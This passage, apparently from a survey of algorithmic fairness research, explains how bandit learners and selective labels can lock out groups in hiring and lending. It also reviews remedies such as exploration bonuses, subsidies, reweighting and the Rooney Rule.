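Measuring regret would not reveal the problem, since the workers are almost equally good. For the same reason, the employer would lose almost nothing by ignoring group membership, which would equalize the workers' prospects. A pass-or-fail interview helps much less. B goes first only if B passes and A fails, and when the interview is almost perfectly accurate, the chance of this is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A sufficiently fine score can bring B's chance of going first close to 50%, since the employer rarely has ties to break by group. Visible variety among candidates therefore helps here too.

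In a larger market with many employers, the gap widens when jobs become scarcer. Workers from B have to wait until employers have tried all the workers from A and enough of them have failed. Workers from B can't overcome this by accepting lower wages, because workers from A can also accept less pay for a chance to prove themselves.

The evidence for lasting disadvantage is weaker when good workers sometimes fail too. Bardhi and colleagues' proof for that case holds only if failures are rare or people are impatient. With p at 50% and a discount rate of 10%, it applies if bad workers fail once every ten years and good workers once every twenty, but not if bad workers fail once a year and good workers once every two years. Their simulations suggest that lasting disadvantage also occurs in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

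It is also unclear whether employers would choose the fairer system. Onuchic argues that in the basic model an employer would prefer to learn from successes. Bardhi and colleagues find the opposite when workers can invest in their skills, if learning is fast and the investment reliably works. The worker who expects to be hired first then has a strong reason to invest, which benefits the employer.

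### Evaluation skill that depends on recent hiring

Most bandit models assume that old data stay useful forever. Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination* instead assumes that a firm judges applicants well only if it has recently hired from their group. Old data become less useful because jobs and applicants change, and because employees who understand a group's qualifications eventually leave.

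Skill in their model has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ². It knows how noisy its evaluations are, so it divides the result by 1 + σ², which pulls every estimate towards the average, as in Phelps's theory. It hires everyone whose estimated skill exceeds a bar τ, which is above average. The hiring rate is therefore

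q = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Noisier evaluation means that fewer applicants clear the bar. In the simplest version of the model, next year's noise variance is 1/(P × q), or one divided by the number of people the firm hired this year from a group with P applicants.

If a group has 20 applicants a year, the bar is 1 and the noise variance starts at 3.5, the firm hires few people at first, but enough to improve its evaluations. The variance falls to about 2.9, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.8 in the following years and settles at 0.43. If it starts at 4.5, it rises to 5.3, then 8.1, then 39, and hiring effectively stops. (The model allows fractions of a hire.) The threshold is about 4.0, so the firm can keep hiring from one group and effectively stop hiring from another with identical skills because it was slightly better at assessing the first group at the start.

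Baek and Makhdoumi prove that this pattern is general. If the bar is low enough for lasting hiring to be possible, there is a threshold for the initial noise below which hiring settles at a positive rate and above which it falls to zero. If the bar is too high, hiring always dies out. They also prove that smaller groups need a better start and settle at a lower hiring rate, as the same example shows for different group sizes:

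| Applicants per year | Highest initial noise variance from which hiring recovers | Eventual hiring rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 11.6% |
| 40 | 5.9 | 13.9% |

With perfect evaluation, the firm would hire 15.9% of any group. Competition for places makes a small group worse off. If the firm has few enough places, hiring from the smaller group goes to zero even when both groups start with the same hiring rate. If it has more places and the groups are similar in size and initial hiring rate, it can keep hiring from both.

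In the basic model, a single year without hires from a group makes the noise infinite, and the group never recovers. Because this is extreme, Baek and Makhdoumi also consider a firm whose noise has an upper limit, for instance because it can apply some of what it learns from other groups. If that limit is below the threshold, every group recovers. The threshold does not change if the noise depends partly on its previous level, so that knowledge fades more slowly.

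They also simulated a firm that fits a regression to ten features of each applicant, with 5,000 applicants per round. If the firm had known enough to identify the best 30% of applicants, it would have hired them. After 100 rounds, it was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25% of applicants, and a larger initial dataset made the second outcome more likely. The firm used data from only the latest round of hires, and it used ridge regression, as do the firms in Komiyama and Noda's model. Ridge regression pulls estimates towards zero, which Baek and Makhdoumi identify as a main cause of the result. A system that kept its old data or used a different starting estimate might therefore behave differently.

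### Telling which case applies

The employer's problem differs across the three models. In Komiyama and Noda's model, the employer uses an inaccurate formula for the group and usually predicts too little skill. In the model of Bardhi and colleagues, the employer's beliefs may be correct, but it has no reason to try the second worker. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, the firm is right about the group's average but cannot tell which members are good. A designer can look for signs of each problem in a system's records.

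Designers can use a system's scores for past candidates to check whether variety is likely to help, without needing outcomes for rejected applicants. In each round, they can compare the highest score in the small group with the highest score outside it. If the group with the higher score changes from time to time, the learner will keep getting data on the small group. Greedy choice will not correct a mistake if one group is always ahead by more than the usual variation.

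Bastani and colleagues propose a more formal test as part of their Greedy-First algorithm. After an initial period, the algorithm computes the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX for each option, where X lists the features of the people who received that option. If this value falls below λ₀t/4 after t rounds, the data on that option are too few or too similar, and the algorithm starts to explore. An option that really is worse for everybody also fails this test, because a good learner would rarely choose it, so a failure does not prove that the learner has underestimated anyone.

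Bardhi and colleagues suggest looking at the distribution of performance to find out which kind of feedback dominates. In jobs such as routine surgery and flying airliners, most results are close to the top and a few are very bad. In research and high-stakes sales, most are ordinary and a few are outstanding. They also suggest an index, the rate of major visible failures divided by the combined rate of major visible failures and successes. A value near 1 indicates that a small early disadvantage is likely to grow. Only results the employer sees count, so software that records only complaints could cause such a disadvantage to grow even in a job with many successes. Bardhi and colleagues cite pay and referral gaps among doctors as consistent with their theory, but leave a direct comparison of medical specialties to future work.

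When the firm's skill at evaluating a group fades, its estimates for that group have the right average but lie too close together. In the example above, their standard deviation is 0.84 when the noise variance is 0.43, and 0.45 when it is 4. A false formula of the kind Komiyama and Noda describe can also narrow the spread of the estimates, but it makes their average too low. The designer should also check whether the system discards old data and whether its predictions for a group get worse after hiring slows. Checking the accuracy of the estimates and predictions requires the firm to keep hiring at least a few people from the group.

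## The selective labels problem: learning only from the people accepted

A lender's own records seldom allow that kind of check, because they have selective labels. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label. Let X be an applicant's recorded features, A the lender's decision (1 to accept, 0 to reject) and Y the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not). The lender sees X for everybody but Y only when A = 1. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this pattern and used the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would return for trial.

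If π(x) is the probability that the lender accepts an applicant with features x, the data on accepted applicants follow the distribution

P(x, y | A = 1) ∝ P(y | x) × π(x) × P(x)

If the lender decides on recorded features alone, the factor π(x) changes the mix of applicants in the data but not the chance of repayment at given features, P(y | x). There is little data where π(x) is small and none where it is zero. If a loan officer also considers the impression an applicant makes in person, people accepted despite a poor file probably had something unrecorded in their favour, so they will repay more often than rejected applicants with the same file.

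### How retraining can confirm an error

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which retraining makes a model worse. (Prediction is "performative" if it changes the people it is about, but the example doesn't require any such change.) Suppose that every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. The model has one weight θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and its predicted probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

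If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be 0, and it would accept all applicants. But if θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so the best-fitting weight is the largest one allowed. With B = 5, the retrained model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, while its predictions for accepted applicants are almost perfect. The example is artificial, since a model with a constant term might instead raise its predictions for everyone. But the lender has no data on the people it never accepts, so the retrained model's predictions for them depend on the form of the model.

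*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) works through a more realistic case, using the distribution of FICO credit scores among white and Black applicants. A new bank profits from a loan if the chance of repayment is above 70%. It starts by lending only to applicants with scores above a cautious cutoff, fits a logistic regression to the results, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. In simulations with 10,000 scores, initial cutoffs of 650 or more led to nearly useless decisions, however much data the bank collected, while more lenient cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal ones.

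Repeated retraining may not help either. Some learning algorithms, such as gradient-boosted trees, change their decisions only in response to errors in the training data, and rejecting someone who would have repaid never appears there as an error. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if the first rule is stricter than the best one, and the accepted cases show no errors, such an algorithm never accepts anyone the first rule rejected. This lock-in affects a type of applicant, so it most harms groups with many members of that type.

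### Why fairness measured on accepted people misleads

Monitoring for unequal treatment may not reveal the problem. Equality of opportunity, a common fairness condition, compares the share of creditworthy people whom the lender accepts in each group. Suppose it accepts 90% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 30% in another, a gap of 60 points. The lender learns who is creditworthy only among the people it accepts, so in its records the share is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap measured this way is zero whatever the lender does.

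They also show that, for two other fairness conditions, a zero gap among accepted people guarantees nothing about the gap in the whole population. Qualification parity requires an equal share of each group to be creditworthy, and accuracy parity requires an equal share of correct decisions in each group. A lender could satisfy qualification parity among accepted people by choosing applicants with similar repayment rates from two groups whose overall rates differ widely. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it compares only acceptance rates.

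Audits that rely on recorded outcomes have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and under American employment law, it matters whether a less discriminatory procedure would serve the employer as well. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that auditors could misjudge both a system's accuracy and whether such an alternative exists. For example, a bail algorithm will look more accurate than it is if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

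A natural next step is to fill in the missing outcomes. The lender trains a predictor on accepted applicants, keeps their real outcomes, and uses predictions for everyone else. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and e the predictor's average error on those people, meaning their predicted repayment rate minus the true one. Accepted members contribute no error, so the estimate for the group equals its true rate plus r × e. Subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives the decomposition that Valdrighi and colleagues prove for qualification rates:

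observed gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

Suppose that 60% of each group would repay. The lender rejects 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. The predictor underestimates the repayment rate of the rejected people by 10 points in group 1 and 2 points in group 0. Group 1 then appears to have a repayment rate of 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52%, and group 0 a rate of 60 − 0.3 × 2 = 59.4%, a gap of 7.4 points even though the true rates are equal.

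The two factors are likely to grow together, because a lender that rejects more of a group observes fewer outcomes from which to predict the missing ones. Their product can also hide a real gap. If group 1 were actually 7.4 points better, the groups would look equal. An algorithm trained to shrink the observed gap may therefore change whom it rejects until the predictor's errors cancel the real gap.

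Under equality of opportunity, the same errors make the lender look fairer than it is. If 80% of accepted applicants repay in both groups, the lender accepts 26.7% of the creditworthy people in group 1 and 93.3% in group 0, a true gap of 66.7 points. With the filled-in outcomes, the gap is only 63.5 points, because the predictor labels some creditworthy rejected applicants as bad risks, which removes them from the comparison.

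### Remedies that need new exploration

Any fixed cutoff leaves some people with no chance of acceptance, so a lender that lowers its cutoff still learns nothing about applicants below the new one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can learn the best rule if every type of applicant has an acceptance probability above zero. Deciding every case by coin flip would meet this condition, but it would be expensive in lending and hard to defend in bail decisions. A much smaller probability is enough, and the acceptances don't have to be random, since a lender could accept every nth applicant whatever their score.

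The "semi-logistic" rule gives each applicant a score s, accepts everyone with a score of zero or more, and accepts the others with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An applicant who scores −1 has a 27% chance of acceptance, and one who scores −4 has a 1.8% chance. Unlike epsilon-greedy exploration, this rule explores mostly among applicants just below the cutoff and never rejects anyone it predicts to be a good risk.

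The lender then has to correct for the uneven chances. To estimate what a new rule would earn, it averages

π_new(x) × A × (Y − c) / π_old(x)

over all applicants, where c is the repayment rate at which loans break even. Dividing by the old acceptance probability means that a borrower who had a 2% chance of a loan counts for 50 people.

This makes the estimate right on average but noisy. Suppose that 1,000 applicants of one type would repay 80% of the time, and the lender accepts each with probability 2%. It makes about 20 loans, and the typical error in the estimated repayment rate is about 20 percentage points. With an acceptance probability of 50%, the error would be about 3 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 reduces the 20-point error to about 9 points, which is still large. The estimates are therefore noisiest for the people the lender knows least about.

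Kilbertus and colleagues tested their method on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had screened with the COMPAS risk tool, treating release as acceptance. Fixed cutoffs did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules overtook them. After about 100 of 200 rounds, the exploring rules also had higher average utility since the start, even after counting the utility lost to exploration. They also had a smaller gap in release rates between white and other defendants, even without a fairness constraint. The experiment treats the COMPAS records as ground truth, although Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably have selective labels too.

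Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, object that this method ignores everything the lender knows about the people it rejected. They find that the method can treat the same person very differently depending on when training stops and on the random numbers that start it. They instead train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each applicant's data into a few hidden variables and then tries to reconstruct the data from them. The network can learn from rejected applicants because most of its training does not require outcomes. A decision rule then uses the hidden variables in place of the raw features.

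In their experiments on real data, training was more stable than with Kilbertus and colleagues' method, and the resulting rules were fairer and more profitable. The approach needs less reweighting, but it still needs exploration, because data on rejected people's features cannot show whether they would have repaid. It also assumes that true ability has the same distribution in every group and that recorded outcomes, such as university grades, measure it with bias. If that assumption is false, the method would correct for a bias that does not exist.

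None of this settles how long exploration is worth its cost. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, answers that question for a single group whose members have no distinguishing features. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default costs c. Wei represents the lender's initial beliefs as a few imaginary outcomes. If p̂ is the success rate over n outcomes, including the imaginary ones, the value of the best policy is

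V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[ p̂ × V(n+1, (np̂+1)/(n+1)) + (1 − p̂) × V(n+1, np̂/(n+1)) ], 0 }

where γ is the value of profit from the next applicant relative to the present one. The first term inside the braces is the value of accepting, which is today's expected profit plus the discounted value of knowing more tomorrow. The zero is the value of rejecting. A rejection teaches the lender nothing, so if rejecting is best now, it will be best for every later applicant as well. Wei proves that the lowest success rate at which the lender should accept starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes arrive.

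For example, let c be 0.8 and γ be 0.99, and suppose that the lender at first considers every repayment rate equally likely. It expects to lose 0.3 on the first applicant but should accept anyway, because a good group would bring profits for a long time. If that applicant defaults, the expected repayment rate falls to one third, and the expected loss on the next loan rises to 0.47. Even learning the group's true rate would now be worth only about 0.26, so the lender should stop lending to the group for good. As in Rothschild's model, even a patient lender following the best possible policy can permanently exclude a good group, and a group that repays 90% of the time faces at least a 10% chance of this. By contrast, Wei shows that a lender who cares about average profit over an unlimited future should never reduce the chance of acceptance to zero.

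The long-term fairness paper by Valdrighi and colleagues covers applicants who differ and whose circumstances change in response to decisions. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm, SELLF, relies on the decomposition, which implies that the true gap is within a given tolerance if the observed gap and the error term are each at most half of it. The lender cannot compute the error on rejected people directly, but it can estimate an upper limit from similar people it accepted earlier. The margin for error in that limit shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted members, so small groups are again at a disadvantage.

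SELLF starts from PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The policy gives each applicant an acceptance probability, and the algorithm trains a predictor on the outcomes of accepted people, reweighted to represent everyone. To keep the weights stable, it bases them on the chance of being accepted by at least one past policy. A type of applicant with a 1% chance under each of ten policies has a 9.6% chance overall, so the weight is about a tenth of what it would be under one policy. The algorithm then penalizes the policy if the observed gap exceeds half the tolerance. A second penalty rises when the policy rejects people unlike those it has accepted before, so the policy can reduce it by accepting some of them.

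Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations based on real data, with a tolerance of 0.05. In the lending simulation, an applicant's credit score runs from 1 to 10, rising by one after repayment and falling by one after a default. POCAR is an earlier algorithm for long-term fairness. The last row shows a version of SELLF that refuses anyone whose acceptance probability is below 25%.

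| Algorithm | True gap, lending | Reward, lending | True gap, bail | True gap, school admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness goal | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR, accepted cases only | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| POCAR, all true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| SELLF with refusals below 25% | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The lending simulation uses equality of opportunity, so the gap among accepted cases is always zero. POCAR therefore has nothing to correct and behaves almost exactly like PPO. SELLF nearly removes the true gap but loses about 23% of the reward. The other results are less clear. No algorithm met the tolerance in school admissions. In the bail simulation, POCAR did worse with all the true outcomes than without them, which suggests that small differences between rows mean little.

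SELLF is also sensitive to the weight on its second penalty. When the weight was too low, the observed gap moved away from the true gap during training. When it was too high, the policy accepted so many people that the true gap widened. Researchers can check each setting against the true gap in a simulation, but a real lender could not.

### Remedies that rely on assumptions

Many institutions cannot experiment, or already have years of records and want to use them. The most direct approach is extrapolation: a lender fits a model to accepted applicants and treats its predictions as outcomes for the rest. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, state the two assumptions that justify this. Among people with the same recorded features, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and people with any given features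 must have had some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues impose the second condition on new decisions, but a lender using past records can only hope that its earlier decisions met it.

Coston and colleagues used extrapolation to search among models of similar accuracy for the one with the smallest gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Their data were 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Extrapolation reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, and testing on funded applicants alone understated the gap for every model. But because nobody knew how the unfunded applicants would have done, the researchers simulated all the outcomes from a model of funded loans. The simulation satisfied the first assumption by design, so the test cannot show whether that assumption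 holds at a real bank.

Lenders can also reweight old records, under the same two assumptions. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues, 2023) does this for selection in several stages, such as a résumé screen followed by an interview. A hired candidate who had a 10% chance of passing the screen and then a 20% chance of getting the job counts as 50 people. On public datasets adapted for the purpose, the method improved precision (the share of selected people who were qualified) by 11.6% and reduced unfairness by 38% compared with the existing selection rule.

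Reweighting the data cannot correct for a type of person whom nobody ever accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard corrections often fail in this setting even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to help infer the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if doctors all decline to test patients who are plainly healthy, but if loan officers consistently refuse a group because of a shared mistake, it would add that mistake to the data.

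Researchers can fill in some of the missing outcomes when some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose that one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70, and that cases are assigned to them at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain the 20 it rates as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are all on record, so researchers can compare them fairly with those of the 70 the strict judge released. The comparison works even if judges rely on information missing from the files, but it provides no outcomes for the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

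Analysts who make none of these assumptions can still calculate limits on the share of a group that is creditworthy. In the earlier example, the lender accepted 20% of group 1 and 80% of them repaid, so 16% of the group are known to be creditworthy. The 80% whom the lender rejected could all be bad risks or all good ones, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Even limits this wide can be useful. Liu and colleagues, for example, show how to test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing rule efficient. If none would, they construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

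Narrower limits require some link between accepted and rejected people. In their paper on performative prediction, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the chance of repayment changes by at most L for each unit of difference in applicants' features. If people at the cutoff repay 70% of the time and L is 0.15, people one unit below it must repay between 55% and 85% of the time, and people two units below between 40% and 100%. The lender then trains its model against the worst case within those limits. In a simulated lending market, this method came closer than retraining on accepted cases to the model a lender would have reached if it had seen every outcome. It still performed well when L was wrong by half. However, a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn L from the people it accepts, because their outcomes don't show how quickly repayment falls below the cutoff. When Valdrighi and colleagues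 estimated L from data, they used a small set of applicants accepted at random.

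## Exploration bonuses, subsidies and temporary quotas in theory

A lender or employer can collect the missing data by accepting a few applicants at random, but upper confidence bound (UCB) methods direct exploration towards the groups it knows least about.

### How the bonus works

For a group with n past hires, Slivkins defines the upper confidence bound as

UCB = average result so far + √(2 ln T / n)

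where T is the total number of rounds. The learner chooses the group with the highest UCB. The second term is the exploration bonus, which halves each time the amount of data quadruples.

Suppose an employer will make 10,000 hires in total. So far, 800 of 1,000 workers from group A have succeeded, and 6 of 10 from group B. A greedy employer would almost certainly never hire from B again. Under the UCB rule, A's bonus is 0.14 and B's is 1.36, so B outranks A by 1.96 to 0.94 and gets the next job. (A success rate above 1 is impossible, but only the ranking matters.)

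If B's workers continue to succeed 60% of the time, B loses its lead after about 154 more hires, when its bonus has shrunk to 0.34. The employer then hires mostly from A. It occasionally returns to B because A's bonus is shrinking too, and B ends up with about 310 of the 10,000 hires. If B's workers instead succeed 80% of the time, B's average rises, and the employer keeps hiring from B until it has almost as many results for B as for A.

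Slivkins proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², no group's UCB ever drops below that group's true average. In this example, the chance that one does is at most one in 50 million. An employer that has settled on a clearly worse group will therefore return to the better one, because the worse group's UCB falls towards its true average while the better group's stays above its own.

The bonus has to be surprisingly large for this to work. An ordinary 95% margin of error for ten observations is about 0.4, less than a third of the UCB bonus. Banihashem and colleagues, who describe the standard UCB rule as "extreme optimism", showed that margins of this kind leave some risk of lock-in.

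*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analyses UCB-VI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of each action in each state and plans ahead with the inflated values. The agent will therefore go through several steps to reach a situation it has little data on. The book also covers the opposite approach for agents that must learn from a fixed set of records, a lower confidence bound, which subtracts the margin. This caution makes sense when no new data will arrive, but it penalizes small groups. In the example, A would score 0.66 and B −0.76.

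### Bonuses for individual candidates

When candidates differ as individuals, the bonus depends on the person as well as the group. In the hiring model of Komiyama and Noda, with a single characteristic x, the UCB for worker i from group g is

xᵢ × (estimate of θ_g) + |xᵢ| × β / √(Σx² + λ)

The sum runs over past hires from the group, λ is the small constant from ridge regression, and β is a multiplier that grows very slowly as data accumulate. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) points out that the bonus in most UCB formulas, including those based on ridge regression, shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

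With the settings of Komiyama and Noda's simulations, and weights known to be no larger than 1, a candidate with an average score of 3 gets a bonus of about 1.4 if the firms have hired 10 people from the group, and 0.17 if they have hired 1,000. As long as scores are positive, the best-scoring member of a group still ranks first within it, so firms explore by hiring the group's most promising candidate. When there are several characteristics, the bonus is largest for people with skills that past hires lacked.

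Komiyama and Noda prove that under the UCB rule, regret over N hires grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike their result for greedy choice, this one does not require equal numbers of candidates or identical groups, and the bound remains reasonable even when candidates vary little.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing a success rate for each group at random from the learner's beliefs in each round and choosing the group with the highest draw. If the employer in the example starts out considering every success rate equally likely, its belief about B after 6 successes and 4 failures is a Beta(7, 5) distribution, with a mean near 58% and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Its belief about A is a narrow distribution centred near 80%.

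B's draw beats A's in about one round in 20, and the employer then hires from B. If B's record reaches 60 successes out of 100, the chance falls below one in 10,000, while a run of successes would raise it. Banihashem and colleagues call this probability matching, because the probability of choosing a group equals the learner's estimated probability that the group is the best. As with UCB, regret grows at the slowest possible rate.

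### Why employers do not explore on their own

An employer that hires only once has no reason to add a bonus, because only later firms can use what it learns. (The worker hired as an experiment may also bear some of the risk.)

Giving each employer a few more hires does not eliminate lock-in. Suppose employers, like the earlier one, know that A succeeds half the time and consider rates of 60% and 40% for B equally likely. Each makes five hires, then passes its records to the next. Once B has four more failures than successes, the probability that B is the better group is about 16.5%. Hiring from B again would then mean 0.067 fewer successes on average, and even if that hire revealed B's true rate, the employer's other four hires could gain only 0.066 on average, so nobody hires from B after that. A group that succeeds 60% of the time therefore has at least a 20% chance of lock-in, compared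 with 67% when employers considered only the next hire and a minimum of 3.9% for the patient employer.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* proves a general version of this result. If each person makes a fixed number of decisions, however large, the group can abandon the better option with positive probability, and expected regret grows linearly. The proof assumes that each choice has a small drawback, such as the time or effort it takes.

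### Paying firms to explore

Komiyama and Noda propose that a government pay each firm a subsidy equal to the exploration bonus of the worker it hires. The firm's payoff from a candidate is then the estimated skill plus the bonus, which is the UCB, so a self-interested firm follows the UCB rule. The total subsidy grows as √N because the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in hiring raises the total only about tenfold.

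The government needs to know the characteristics of the person hired and the group's past results, but nothing about the rejected candidates. Komiyama and Noda prove that theirs is the cheapest subsidy with this property. If the government could also observe the rejected candidates, it could pay just enough to change the firm's decision. In the example with 10 and 1,000 past hires, it would pay 0.2 (the gap between the two groups' averages) for each of the 154 extra hires from B. The total would be about 31, compared with 83 for the full bonus.

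*Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) studies platforms such as Prosper, where individual lenders decide whom to fund. A choice is fair if it does not favour a less qualified applicant over a more qualified one. A platform that sees everything the lenders see can make every choice fair with subsidies that total about √T over T choices. A regulator often knows much less. If it sees only which group each lender chose, and applicants differ as individuals, then either the total subsidy or the number of unfair choices must grow linearly with T.

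Whether subsidies are worthwhile also depends on how well greedy choice performs without them. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) developed another scheme with sublinear cost, but found that greedy choice did well on real data. The payments had a consistent advantage only on some artificial datasets.

### A subsidy that ends

The UCB subsidy never stops completely. Komiyama and Noda consider this a drawback, since permanent programmes are harder to defend politically and expensive to run. Their hybrid rule pays the bonus only while it exceeds

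a × σₓ × (size of the estimated weight)

where σₓ is the standard deviation of the characteristic and a is a number the government chooses. With a = 1, the subsidy ends when the uncertainty about a candidate is smaller than the typical difference in predicted skill between candidates. From then on, variety among candidates is enough to keep firms learning.

In the simulated market, σₓ is 2. If firms estimate the minority weight at 1, the threshold is 2, and a candidate with an average score stops qualifying after about five minority hires, while one who scores 6 stops after about 22. If firms have underestimated the weight at 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and subsidies for average candidates would last about 150 hires unless the new data corrected the estimate first. The rule therefore gives the most support to a group that firms rate too low.

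The hybrid rule's regret still grows as √N, but its total subsidy stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. The proof compares the two rules after the same history and shows that the hybrid rule hires any given candidate at least a fixed fraction as often as the UCB rule. A larger a increases regret. The subsidy depends on a through the factor exp(3a²/4)/a², which is lowest when a is about 1.15, so the value of 1 that Komiyama and Noda used nearly minimizes it.

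In their simulations, the hybrid rule had slightly lower regret than the UCB rule, probably because the UCB rule explored more than it needed to. They observed no perpetual underestimation under the hybrid rule. However, its guarantee is narrower because the proof assumes identical groups and candidates who vary in every characteristic, which excludes models with a constant term for each group.

### The Rooney Rule

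Subsidies are often difficult to introduce, so Komiyama and Noda also analyse the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. The rule began in the US National Football League and is named after Dan Rooney, who chaired the league's diversity committee. Amazon and Facebook later adopted versions of it.

In the model, each firm invites two finalists, learns something extra about each from an interview, and hires the one with the higher total. Without the rule, both finalists can come from the majority in every round, and the probability that the minority is underestimated forever again does not approach zero as hiring continues. For 1,000 hires, 14 majority candidates per round are enough for the proof, compared with ten without interviews.

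With the rule, an underrated minority candidate can win the job through a good interview, and the hire then gives firms new data on the group. How often this happens depends on how much interviews reveal, so short, uninformative interviews would satisfy the rule but rarely correct the underrating. Suppose firms underrate a minority finalist by 3 points compared with an equally good majority finalist. If the standard deviation of each finalist's interview result is 2 points, the minority finalist wins about 14% of the time. If it is 1 point, the chance falls to 1.7%, and if it is half a point, to about one in 90,000.

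Komiyama and Noda give the rule a mixed verdict because it can exclude skilled majority candidates. With ten majority and two minority candidates, and equal average quality in both groups, the two best candidates both belong to the majority in 68% of rounds. In those rounds, the rule keeps the second-best candidate from getting an interview, even if firms have learned to judge both groups perfectly. Regret under the rule, measured against a fully informed firm that chooses finalists freely, therefore grows linearly. In the simulations, regret was higher under the rule than with no policy.

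Ending the rule after 100 of 1,000 rounds gave lower regret and fairer hiring. By then, firms had enough data to choose finalists well on their own. This supports Komiyama and Noda's case for temporary affirmative action. However, the right stopping point depends on how quickly firms learn, and ending the rule too soon could leave the underestimate in place.

### When recorded outcomes are biased

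All these policies assume that a firm learns how good a worker is after hiring them. In many jobs, the firm learns only how a manager rates the worker. An exploration bonus can lead to more of these ratings, but it doesn't correct any bias in them.

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, model a fixed bias. For example, suppose workers from B are worth 0.7 on average and workers from A are worth 0.6, but managers rate everyone from B 0.1 too low and everyone from A 0.1 too high. The UCB rule will try B until its estimate of B's average rating is reliably close to 0.6, and then settle on A. Regret then grows by about 0.1 per round, and further hires from B would only make the employer more confident in the wrong ranking.

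Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm estimates the bias by comparing ratings across groups after allowing for people's other features. These comparisons may involve options already known to be poor, so regret grows faster, as T^(2/3) instead of √T over T rounds. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The method works only if the features predict true performance in the same way for both groups. Otherwise the algorithm could treat a real difference between the groups as bias. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (2019) also corrects ratings for bias, but assumes that the groups' true averages are equal. Ratings alone are not enough to test either assumption.

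The bias may also change with the learner's own choices. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, study affinity bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself. Today's hires join tomorrow's hiring committee, so a group's ratings rise as its share of the committee grows. The average rating of group i is

μᵢ × f(group i's share of everyone on the committee)

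where μᵢ is the group's true average and f is a function that never falls as the share rises. In the simplest case, f is the share itself.

Suppose A's true average is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, but the committee starts with 100 members from A and 10 from B. A's average rating is 0.36 and B's is 0.05. B will look better than A only if its share of the committee exceeds 40%. The UCB bonus leads the employer to try B, but B's results look poor, so the employer mostly hires from A. This raises A's share and makes A look even better.

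Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can have linear regret in this setting. They also simulate 20,000 rounds with these true averages and a range of starting committees, using UCB and two versions of EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably. When the committee starts with many more members from A, all three algorithms are more likely than not to choose A in most rounds. The algorithms sometimes do so even when the committee starts with more members from B.

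Knowing the exact bias would not solve the problem. An employer could divide each rating by the group's share to get a figure that is right on average, but for a group with a 5% share, this multiplies the random error by 20, so the estimates would be least reliable for the group that most needs them.

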